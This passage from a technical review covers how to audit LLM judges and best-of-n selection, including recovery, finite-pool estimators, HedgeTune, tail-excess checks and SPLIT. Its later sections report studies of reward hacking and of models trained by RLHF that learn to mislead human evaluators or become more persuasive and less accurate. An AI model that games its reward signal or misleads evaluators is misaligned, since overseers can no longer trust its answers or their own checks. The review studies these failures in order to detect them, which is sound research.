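Even with good labels, a poorly chosen summary statistic can hide a judge's failure. A popular choice is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels across all prompts and answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg shows that this correlation can be reasonably high even when selecting answers by the judge's scores improves quality little.

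The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four answers: two from a Llama 70B model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. The correlation between these scores and the reference labels was 0.47.

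Landesberg measured the value of selection by recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best candidate − quality of a random pick)

Recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking.

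The overall correlation was misleading because most of it came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the labels even if it can't identify the best answer to a given prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and labels, the correlation fell to 0.27.

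Ties made selection worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. The selected answer is then a random pick with an average quality of 0.74, even if the judge correctly rates answers to this prompt above answers to most other prompts.

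The reference labels limit what we can conclude about expert opinion from these results. Landesberg took them from an existing dataset without recomputing them. Landesberg and Narayan describe a matching dataset of Chatbot Arena prompts whose labels were GPT-5 scores, not human verdicts. It has the same five sources of answers (the four above and a deliberately bad one). Their judge was the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano, whereas Landesberg's later paper lists GPT-5 as the judge. If both descriptions are accurate and the labels are the same, the main test compared GPT-5 with itself, and the 21% would measure how well one set of model scores reproduces another. The distinction between the two correlations doesn't depend on who supplied the labels.

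Audit results also depend on which candidates are included. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the good ones. A pilot closer to ordinary best-of-n drew all four candidates from one model and used GPT-5.2's scores as labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. That figure is very rough because the pilot used only 24 prompts, but it is a good reason to audit the candidates the system will actually choose among.

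Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can break ties. On 7,000 pairs, this raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But when the judge compared every pair among four candidates to pick the winner, recovery was lower than with separate scores. It fell from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts. A judging method that works at n = 2 therefore needs to be tested again at the n the team plans to use.

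The correlation within prompts is more informative than the overall correlation, but like other measures that average over all answers, it can miss convincing errors. In the running example, the correlation between an answer's rank and its correctness is 0.78, compared with 0.79 for a judge that makes no convincing errors and ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

Recovery reveals the problem if the team measures it at the right n. In the running example, it falls from 97% at n = 4 to 61% at n = 64 and −3% at n = 256. However, identifying the best candidate may require a verdict on every candidate, or up to 64 per prompt at n = 64. Experts can usually judge only enough answers to compute the numerator, so the audit should report the accuracy of winners at each n alongside the accuracy of a single random answer.

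For a nested audit, the most useful figures are the number of prompts, the number on which the winner changed, and how many of those changes made the result worse or better. The difference between the last two counts should have a margin of error. Readers also need to know how the team chose the prompts, how the system broke ties, and how many answers the experts declined to judge or left undecided.

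Choosing prompts at random is hard to improve on. Landesberg simulated concentrating labels on prompts where the judge's two highest scores are close, since the judge's choice seems least certain there. The resulting estimates of recovery had 20% more variance than under random choice when a quarter of the prompts were labeled, and twice the variance when half were.

### What experts found among accepted answers

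Experts often find many errors in answers that an automatic filter has accepted. *Mining or Synthesis?* had Qwen3-8B answer each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. In the two harder groups, all the earlier attempts had failed.

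Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two language models checked 1,000 from each group. The table shows the share of accepted responses that each evaluator judged wrong.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
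| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The DeepSeek model reported at most about half as many errors as the mathematicians did, and the Qwen model about a quarter as many. The upward trend appeared in both models' results, so a team relying on either model could have seen that something was wrong but would have badly underestimated the number of errors.

With 100 responses per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be. Only one mathematician checked each response, so the results don't show how often experts would disagree. Many of the errors may be faulty reasoning that reached the right final answer, since the program checked only the final answer, while the language models were instructed to give sound reasoning as well.

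The explanation in the paper is an application of Bayes' rule. Let α be the probability that the model solves a problem correctly, and ε the probability that the filter accepts a wrong response. If the filter accepts every correct response, the share of accepted responses that are wrong is

Ψ = (1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

For example, if a filter accepts 26% of wrong responses, then 28% of accepted responses are wrong on a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, and 49% are wrong on one that it solves 21% of the time. These results match the mathematicians' results for the easiest and hardest groups, but other combinations of acceptance and solve rates would too.

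As with other judges that only accept or reject, this share does not depend on n for any single problem, so the mathematicians' results don't show a turning point. The share rises from group to group because problems that still have no accepted response after several attempts tend to be the ones the model can't solve. The results do show that the number of failed attempts is a useful warning and takes no extra work to record. They also show that an audit should report accuracy separately for prompts where the judge accepted a response only after several attempts.

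Research mathematics is a harder test because the model often cannot solve the problem at all. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The agent's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, reduced the output to 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly filtered these to 27, which specialists then examined closely.

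The mathematicians could classify 200 of the 212 responses as right or wrong. Of these, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. If every response the verifier rejected was wrong, it accepted only about 22% of the wrong ones. Wrong responses still outnumbered correct ones by about two to one among those it accepted, because so few of the original responses were correct.

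Only 13 of the 63 correct solutions answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 solved a version, often a trivial one, that the wording allowed but Erdős did not intend. So the filter's accuracy was 31.5% or 6.5%, depending on what the mathematicians counted as success. Finding out whether a solution was already in the literature, and whether it addressed the intended problem, took them longer than checking the mathematics.

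When a system may withhold an answer, an audit needs to report both the share of problems it solves and the share of its submissions that are correct. In the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, two or three referees graded each submission on a scale from −1 to 1, and a problem without a submission scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, on the ten problems, the AI agent ProofCouncil had nine correct submissions and GPT-6 Astra had seven. Siege, a system based on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted solutions to only five problems and got three right, so it was correct on 30% of the problems but 60% of its submissions. The 30% is useful for estimating how many problems Siege will solve, and the 60% for deciding whether to trust a proof it submits.

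ProofCouncil's results were lower in an earlier round. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the referees judged six of its ten submissions correct up to minor revisions and asked for major revisions to a seventh, in which they found partial progress. An audit that recorded only "accept" or "revise" would have grouped that seventh submission with proofs that needed small corrections.

Experts have fewer errors to find when results have already passed a much stricter filter. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 had all passed Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 expert assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. The assessments varied in depth, and one reviewer wanted major revisions to a proof that was too compressed to check fully. Lean establishes only that the formal statement follows from its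 assumptions, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches the published theorem.

OpenAI's larger release in October 2026 had less checking behind it. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that the company published 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half the manuscripts were unverified at the time. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu presents, found mistakes that the company's internal model had overlooked in eleven OpenAI preprints. These counts don't give an error rate because nobody drew the manuscripts at random. Specialists could estimate the share with errors to within about ten percentage points by checking a random sample of 100.

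## Estimating error among the winners and computing n

Expert verdicts on the winners at n = 12 and n = 64 measure accuracy only at those two values. If the experts label a whole pool of candidates instead, a team can calculate accuracy at every n up to the size of the pool, because a pool of 256 answers contains many smaller sets that best-of-n could have drawn.

### One labelled pool, every n

Suppose a team has K answers to a prompt, each with a score from the judge and a label from an expert. To estimate accuracy at n, it could pick n of the answers at random, look up the label of the highest-scoring one, and repeat this many times. A formula gives the average over all possible sets directly. Number the answers from 1 for the lowest score to K for the highest, and let r_j be the true quality of answer j. Answer j wins when the set contains it and the other n − 1 answers all come from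 the j − 1 below it, so

V̂(n) = Σ r_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum runs from j = n to j = K. The team then averages V̂(n) over its prompts. Coste and colleagues used this estimator in experiments with panels of reward models. They credit it to Nakano and colleagues' 2021 work on the question-answering system WebGPT, and they call the alternative of drawing new answers for each n very wasteful.

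A pool of five answers might be, from lowest score to highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. A single random answer is then right 40% of the time. The pool contains ten possible pairs. The top answer wins four of them, and the next three answers win three, two and one. The right answers rank second and third, so accuracy at n = 2 is (3 + 2)/10, or 50%. The same counting gives 40% at n = 3, 20% at n = 4 and 0% at n = 5. Five labels are enough to show accuracy rising and then falling as n grows, though only for this prompt.

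The estimator is unbiased for every n up to K, but it is less precise at large n. At n = K, only the top answer to each prompt counts, so labeling all 256 answers to each prompt gives no more information about n = 256 than labeling only the winners. Labels on answers to the same prompt also tend to be correlated, because some prompts are easy and others hard. Gui and colleagues therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole prompts with all their answers. When several answers tie, they give each the average quality of the tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

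### Which answers to label

Labelling 256 answers to each of 100 prompts takes 25,600 verdicts, and most of them hardly affect the estimate. The top 56 answers in each pool carry 95% of the weight at n = 12, and the top 11 carry that much at n = 64.

Comparing n with 2n narrows the choice further. Doubling n moves a quarter of the total weight from answers below the quantile 2^(−1/n) to answers above it. For n = 12, this boundary is the 94.4th percentile. In the running example, 30% of answers are correct and the top 0.5% are convincing errors. If each answer counts in proportion to the weight it gains or loses, answers above the boundary are right 78% of the time and answers below it 95% of the time. Going from n = 12 to n = 24 therefore lowers accuracy by a quarter of that 17-point difference, or 4.2 points.

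This suggests an efficient way to use scarce labels. For each prompt, the team picks one answer at random, with probability proportional to the weight it gains or loses when n doubles, and an expert labels it. A wrong answer above the boundary counts as −0.5, a wrong answer below it as +0.5, and a correct answer as 0. The average estimates the change in accuracy. In the running example, about 140 labels give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from n = 12 to n = 24, whereas the nested audit in the previous section needed about 290.

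The audit needs fewer verdicts because it scores wrong answers ±0.5 and correct ones 0. If the team instead gave the ±0.5 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, with the signs reversed, the average would still estimate the same change, but the audit would need about 935 verdicts. Most answers near the top are correct, so nearly every verdict would add +0.5 or −0.5, and it would take many more verdicts for these to cancel out.

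Sometimes the labels already exist and nobody chose the answers by rank, as when each user rates the one ordinary answer they saw. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, estimate V(n) from one such label per prompt:

1. Train or choose a predictor of true quality, which need not be accurate.
2. Draw a pool of further answers to each prompt, score them with the judge, and leave them unlabelled.
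3. Use the finite-pool formula to calculate the winner's average predicted quality at each n.
4. Correct the result with the labelled answer. If its quantile is u, add n·uⁿ⁻¹ times the difference between its label and its predicted quality.

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is how many times more likely best-of-n is to return that answer than a single draw. The team can estimate u as the share of pool answers that score lower, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. The correction makes the estimate right on average even when the predictor is poor.

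With ordinary labels, however, the estimate can be noisy at large n. Suppose that in the running example the predictor rates every convincing error as correct and makes no other mistakes. With 1,000 prompts and one ordinary label each, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points at n = 12 and 12 points at n = 64. Labeling 1,000 actual winners instead would reduce these to 0.8 and 1.4 points. The estimate from ordinary labels is so noisy at n = 64 because only about five of the 1,000 labels fall on convincing errors, and each of those five has a very large weight.

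Schweisthal and colleagues account for this noise when they choose n. For each candidate value, they compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over n = 1, and they widen the bounds so that all of them hold at once. They then pick the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. With enough data, this rule is highly likely to do no worse than a single draw.

Training on a judge's scores suffers from the same shortage of useful labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* tested two ways of collecting expert labels to correct a judge, on clinical notes and on a task designed to produce flattery. The paper reports that reward hacking persisted when experts labelled the model's ordinary outputs, but decreased when they labelled outputs chosen to cover what training might favour.

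### Solving for the peak

HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, solves an equation for the n at which V(n) stops rising. It starts from a set of answers with both judge scores and true scores. It converts each judge score to a quantile u, which gives the response curve Q(u), and then finds the n that satisfies

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the derivative of V(n), with n treated as a continuous number. HedgeTune solves the equation numerically and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

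The running example has an exact solution. Q is 1 between u = 0.695 and u = 0.995 and 0 elsewhere, and the integral of (1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ is uⁿ ln u. The equation becomes

0.995ⁿ ln 0.995 = 0.695ⁿ ln 0.695

so n = ln(ln 0.695 / ln 0.995) / ln(0.995/0.695) = 11.9, which rounds to 12, the true turning point.

That calculation uses the exact Q, but a team has to estimate Q from a sample. If it labels 200 random answers and 30% are correct, one convincing error in the sample leads to n = 12, two to n = 10 and three to n = 9, all reasonable choices. But 37% of such samples contain no convincing errors. The estimated Q then never falls, the equation has no solution, and the data seem to support an unlimited n. As Schweisthal and colleagues point out, HedgeTune doesn't measure its own uncertainty, so it gives no warning of this.

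Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a curve with a known peak, which it found. True quality on this curve is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so V(n) is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). This is largest at n = √156, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good.

Their second test used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, all written by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality. They built a faulty judge that agreed with those scores except on the highest-scoring summaries, where its score fell as true quality rose. The fault covered 5% to 20% of the summaries, depending on the version. They measured success by how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%. This rate rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune found the peak in each version.

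They also used the method to tune soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random, favouring higher scores by an adjustable amount. Even when the fault covered only the top 5% of answers, the tuned version did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

A third test used AlpacaFarm prompts and judges whose faults the researchers had not written in by hand. They trained Pythia reward models of 44 million parameters as judges on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, served as the ground truth. With some judges, the true score rose and then fell as n grew, and stopping at the peak avoided the loss. Others disagreed with AlpacaRM from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. Khalaf and colleagues say that an ordinary search over settings can find a good choice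 in cases like these, without HedgeTune. But their search compared the settings using AlpacaRM's scores, which were available for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all.

They acknowledge that needing true scores is a main limitation and suggest getting them once, from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The resulting n is best by the substitute's scores, which may share the first judge's errors.

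When a team has labels for a whole pool, HedgeTune adds little to the finite-pool formula. A computer can calculate V̂(n) for every n up to K almost instantly, and the largest value is the estimated peak. This also avoids the risk that HedgeTune returns a minimum when the curve turns more than once.

### Auditing the top scores

Gui and colleagues propose a simpler check they call tail excess, which is the average true quality of the highest-scoring answers minus the average true quality of all answers. If it is negative, the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than random ones. Like best-of-n, tail excess uses the order of the judge's scores but not their size.

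They used it to set a cap on n in a public collection with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task. The answers came from four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the five tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions. Thirteen reward models acted as judges, which made 65 combinations of task and judge. For each combination, the procedure was:

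1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. In the first half, subtract the average accuracy of all 32 answers from that of the top four.
3. If the result is negative, calculate accuracy at n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32, and cap n at the best of these. Otherwise keep n = 32.
4. Measure the gain from this choice on the second half.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

The split (cross-fitting) keeps a lucky pattern in one half from both suggesting a cap and confirming it.

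Tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. The table shows the results for these six judges, with tail excess and losses in percentage points of accuracy.

| Judge on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best n | Loss at n = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
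| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

With four of the six judges, selection made results worse from the second sample on. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include a description of it.

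Capping n raised accuracy on the held-out halves by an average of 9.2 points for these six judges and 0.85 points over all 65 combinations. A version of soft best-of-n tuned on the same labels raised it by 9.2 and 0.68 points. The labels were therefore useful, but a hard cap was not clearly better than soft best-of-n.

Tail excess predicted very well where a cap would help. AUC is the chance that a case where the cap reliably helped gets a higher risk score than a case where it didn't, so random scores would give 0.5. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for simple ranking accuracy and 0.355 for the spread of the top scores, which requires no labels. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. Only nine of the 130 halves had a cap that reliably helped, so all of these figures rest on few cases.

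Ranking accuracy did so well because the failing judges were poor overall, and none ranked more than 54% of the pairs correctly. This collection contains no clear case like the judge in the running example, which ranks 99.3% of pairs correctly and still goes wrong at large n.

In the running example, tail excess is misleadingly positive even though V(n) falls after n = 12. Half of the top 1% of answers are correct and half are convincing errors, so their accuracy is 50%, compared with 30% overall, and the tail excess is +20 points. With 32 answers per prompt, the top four are right 96% of the time, for an excess of +66 points. The procedure would therefore keep n = 32, where accuracy is 85%, instead of reducing n to 12, where it is 93%.

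A positive excess shows only that the top answers are better than average. In the running example, the excess would turn negative only for slices narrower than the top 0.7%, and best-of-n does worse than a random answer only once n reaches 241. To find the turning point, the team should compare the top answers with those just below them, as in the comparison around the 94.4th percentile. If it has already labelled the pool, it can skip the test for a negative excess and choose the n with the best V̂(n), though noise may sometimes lead it to set a cap.

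The result also depends on which model writes the answers. On MBPP+, Eurus's tail excess was +13.0 points for answers from a Llama model and −12.7 points for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. A team that changes this model therefore needs new labels, even if it keeps the same judge and task.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

SPLIT, the method in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, fits a statistical model to a small labelled pilot and uses it to plan for other values of n. It can also decide which language models should write the answers and how often to check each one. It works in four steps:

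1. Draw between 8 and 64 answers to each of a set of tasks, and collect their labels and the judge's verdicts.
2. Estimate how the model's success rate varies between tasks.
3. Estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, whether this depends on the task, and how often repeated checks make the same mistake.
4. Predict accuracy for every affordable plan and choose the best.

The second step matters because averages can be very misleading. Llama 3 8B solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

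*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested the plans by fitting the model on half of the tasks and comparing the model's choices on the other half with the best plan in hindsight. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, for the model's choices and for a fixed rule.

| Test | What SPLIT chose | Loss with SPLIT | Loss with a fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, simulated judge | Models and number of answers | 0.54 | 12.35 (always use the strongest model) |
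| Programming contests, real tests | Models and number of answers | 0.62 | 0.94 (always use the strongest model) |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | Answers or extra checks | 0.06 | 1.69 (nine checks per answer) |
| GPQA, language-model judges | Answers or extra checks | 0.02 | 2.58 (one check per answer) |
| SWE-bench Verified, language-model judge | Score needed for acceptance | 0.33 | 2.62 (always 0.5) |

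The SWE-bench figure comes from the better of two versions of the judge model. When SPLIT chose between the versions itself, the loss was 0.56 points.

These losses are smaller than the errors in SPLIT's predictions. On MATH, its worst prediction at each budget was off by 11.1 points on average, but the plan it chose lost only 0.54 points. The loss can't exceed the error on the chosen plan minus the error on the best one, so any error common to both cancels. Most of the error was common to all plans because the two halves of the tasks differed in difficulty. The paper also proves a limit on the loss, but the limit's sampling-error term alone is 60 points for the programming test, so the evidence for small losses is experimental.

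In all five tests, the system picked at random among the accepted answers. With this rule, success on a given task never falls as n grows, so the tests show that SPLIT can divide a budget well but not that it can find the n beyond which success falls. For ordinary best-of-n, SPLIT instead sorts the judge's scores into 20 bins, estimates how many right and wrong answers are in each, and calculates how often the winner comes from each bin.

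This calculation treats all answers in the top bin as tied, so it can overestimate accuracy when the judge scores errors above the correct answers in that bin. Suppose the top bin in the running example holds the highest-scoring 5% of answers. It then contains nine correct answers for every convincing error. The estimated peak, n = 14, is close to the truth, but the predicted accuracy at n = 256 is 90%, when the true accuracy is 28%.

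SPLIT was less accurate than simple curve fitting on ordinary best-of-n. With six attempts at each SWE-bench task as the pilot, it predicted success for up to 16 attempts with an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 points for a power law fitted to the pilot results. SPLIT's predictions also depended heavily on the shape it assumed for the distribution of the highest scores. At n = 16, it overestimated success by 2.4 points when it took the shape from the data and underestimated it by 7.4 points when it assumed a bell curve.

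Curve fitting was also slightly better at predicting how often at least one answer is correct, with an error of 2.6 points compared with SPLIT's 3.3. SPLIT was much better when a simulated judge limited success. Its predictions up to n = 8,192 from 32 answers per task were off by 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the power law, because the power law kept rising after actual success had levelled off. A single power law can't rise and then fall, so it can't predict a turning point even if it fits the early part of the curve well.

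A pilot also becomes outdated when a stronger model replaces the one that wrote its answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that the original tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, accepted 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. The stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch, so an n calculated for the older model could be far too high for the newer one.

### Labels, assumptions and reach

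| Method | Labels | Main assumption | Beyond the labelled pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HedgeTune | A true score for every answer it uses | Quality turns at most once as n grows | The equation accepts any n, but the data don't cover the highest scores |
| Tail-excess audit | 32 per prompt, about 500 prompts per task | Harmful selection makes the top answers worse than average | No result |
| SPLIT | Usually 8 to 64 per task, on 64 or more tasks | The fitted model describes task difficulty and the judge's errors | Predicts any n, if the model holds for rarer answers |

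All three methods assume that the labelled prompts resemble those the system will receive later. SPLIT also assumes that answers to the same task are independent, and the paper warns that near-duplicate answers could bias the predictions, especially at large n.

The tail-excess audit's labelled pools are enough to choose between n = 4 and n = 32, and the direct estimate V̂(n) makes the fewest assumptions. SPLIT is more useful when the team must also choose between models or decide how many checks to buy, because labelling a separate pool for every combination would cost too much.

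Only SPLIT has a record of accurate predictions far beyond its pilot, mainly with judges that accept or reject answers. With a judge that ranks answers, a pilot can miss rare convincing errors, just as a labelled pool can. If one answer in 10,000 is such an error, a pilot of 2,048 labels has an 81% chance of including none, yet these errors would make up 56% of the winners at n = 8,192.

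## When the expert can be fooled too

An expert audit treats the experts' verdicts as the truth. If the experts accept some of the convincing errors that the judge selects, the audit counts those errors as correct, which makes a large n look better than it is.

### What missed errors do to an audit

In the running example, suppose the experts accept every correct answer, reject every plain error, and miss a share m of the convincing errors. They then approve this share of the winners:

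A(n) = m + (1 − m) · 0.995ⁿ − 0.695ⁿ

At m = 0, this is the true accuracy. At m = 0.5, the experts behave like the earlier held-out judge that caught half of the convincing errors, and their approval peaks at n = 14 instead of n = 12. An extra sample does as much good as before, but the experts see only half of the harm, so the visible harm outweighs the good only at a larger n.

| Convincing errors missed | Estimated turning point | True accuracy there | Approval at n = 64 (true accuracy 72.6%) |
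| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 12 | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 14 | 92.6% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 18 | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| 99% | 25 | 88.2% | 99.7% |
| 100% | None | – | 100% |

The estimated turning point rises by about two each time the share of errors that the experts catch falls by half. A team whose experts miss half of the convincing errors would therefore lose only 0.3 points of accuracy by following its audit.

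Going from n = 12 to n = 24 lowers true accuracy by 4.2 points but expert approval by only 1.5, because the experts notice every error that the change fixes but only half of the errors that it introduces. A nested audit would therefore need about 1,400 prompts, instead of 290, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

These figures assume that the experts are equally likely to miss any convincing error. But the features that raise the judge's scores may also fool the experts. Suppose the experts miss the half of the convincing errors that the judge scores highest and catch the other half. Approval still peaks at n = 14 and falls to 75% at around n = 276, but then it rises again because more and more winners come from the half that the experts miss. At n = 1,000, the experts approve 92% of the winners, and fewer than 1% are correct.

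### Evidence that optimised answers mislead people

The best-known experiment on this used training instead of best-of-n. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its answers earn higher scores from a reward model or a similar signal. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

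For the passages, 35 evaluators saw the model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two options was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often both groups approved wrong answers on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
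| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the passages, the evaluators ended up approving more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than guessing between the two options. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become careless. In programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

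Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind the passage results and found a serious flaw, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never saw the passages, and the training cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a clear answer. The model could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human approval can encourage misleading answers.

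The flaw makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, but the experiment is still relevant to best-of-n. A judge that cannot check an argument can only prefer arguments that sound right, and the evaluators found such arguments more convincing even though they could read the passage. The sizes of the increases don't apply to best-of-n, because training changes what a model writes, while best-of-n only selects from what it already writes.

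*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later tested best-of-n itself, in conversations about political issues between language models and British adults, and measured how far the adults' opinions moved. At each turn, a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. With Llama models and 12 candidates, selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With commercial models and 12 or 20 candidates, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points, possibly because those models' candidate replies were more alike.

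This judge selected for persuasiveness, and nobody had asked the participants to find mistakes. The loss of accuracy may also be a side effect of making more factual claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can select replies from a dozen candidates that are more persuasive and slightly less accurate. It doesn't show how the effect grows with n.

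Smaller studies suggest why reviewers miss errors. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbot answers treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who corrected AI-generated labels had a slight tendency to report too few errors, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

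Experts also use shortcuts. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell" before they check the steps. This works because people with poor mathematical intuition usually leave superficial faults in their proofs. If a judge prefers polished proofs, the wrong proofs it selects will be polished too, and experts could lose this warning sign.

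Specialists sometimes disagree or change their minds about AI-written proofs. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) says the company at first thought its proof for one First Proof problem was likely correct, then decided it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that six proofs by Google DeepMind's Aletheia appeared correct, though experts disagreed about one of them.

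Such cases matter when experts make the final check. *QED* (2026) describes a system whose verifier accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. The paper reports no false positives, but it would not have counted an error that fooled both the verifier and the experts. Even if the experts missed nothing, 17 correct proofs are compatible with an error rate of up to 16% among the proofs the verifier accepts.

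None of these studies measured how many wrong winners specialists accept at different values of n, so they don't supply a value of m for a real audit.

### Errors in the reference

Experts can also make errors unrelated to the judge's, and these have a different effect. Afrin and Shihab work out this effect for any reference, meaning an outside measure of quality such as an expert's rating or a held-out judge's score. Suppose the reference gives an answer a score of q + η, where q is the answer's true quality and η is the reference's error. Leaving aside the judge's general leniency, a team that estimates the judge's error by subtracting the reference's score from the judge's score gets e − η instead of the true error e.

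The same η appears in the estimated error of every judge. If it is independent of the judges' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the variance of each judge's estimated error and to the covariance of each pair. An error that all the judges shared would have the same effect. The judges' disagreement doesn't change, because η cancels when one judge's estimated error is subtracted from another's.

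For example, take four judges with independent errors of variance 0.10, and a reference whose error also has variance 0.10. The panel's average error has a variance of 0.025, but a team using that reference would estimate 0.125. The judges' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5, making the panel look equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab's earlier figure of 1.6 for four real reward models also relied on a single reference, another reward model, so some of the error those four appeared to share may have been the reference's.

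A second reference can remove this distortion. The team estimates the panel's average error e once with each reference and takes the covariance of the two estimates:

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

This holds if η₁, η₂ and e are all uncorrelated. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one very noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626, and two equally noisy ones gave 0.623.

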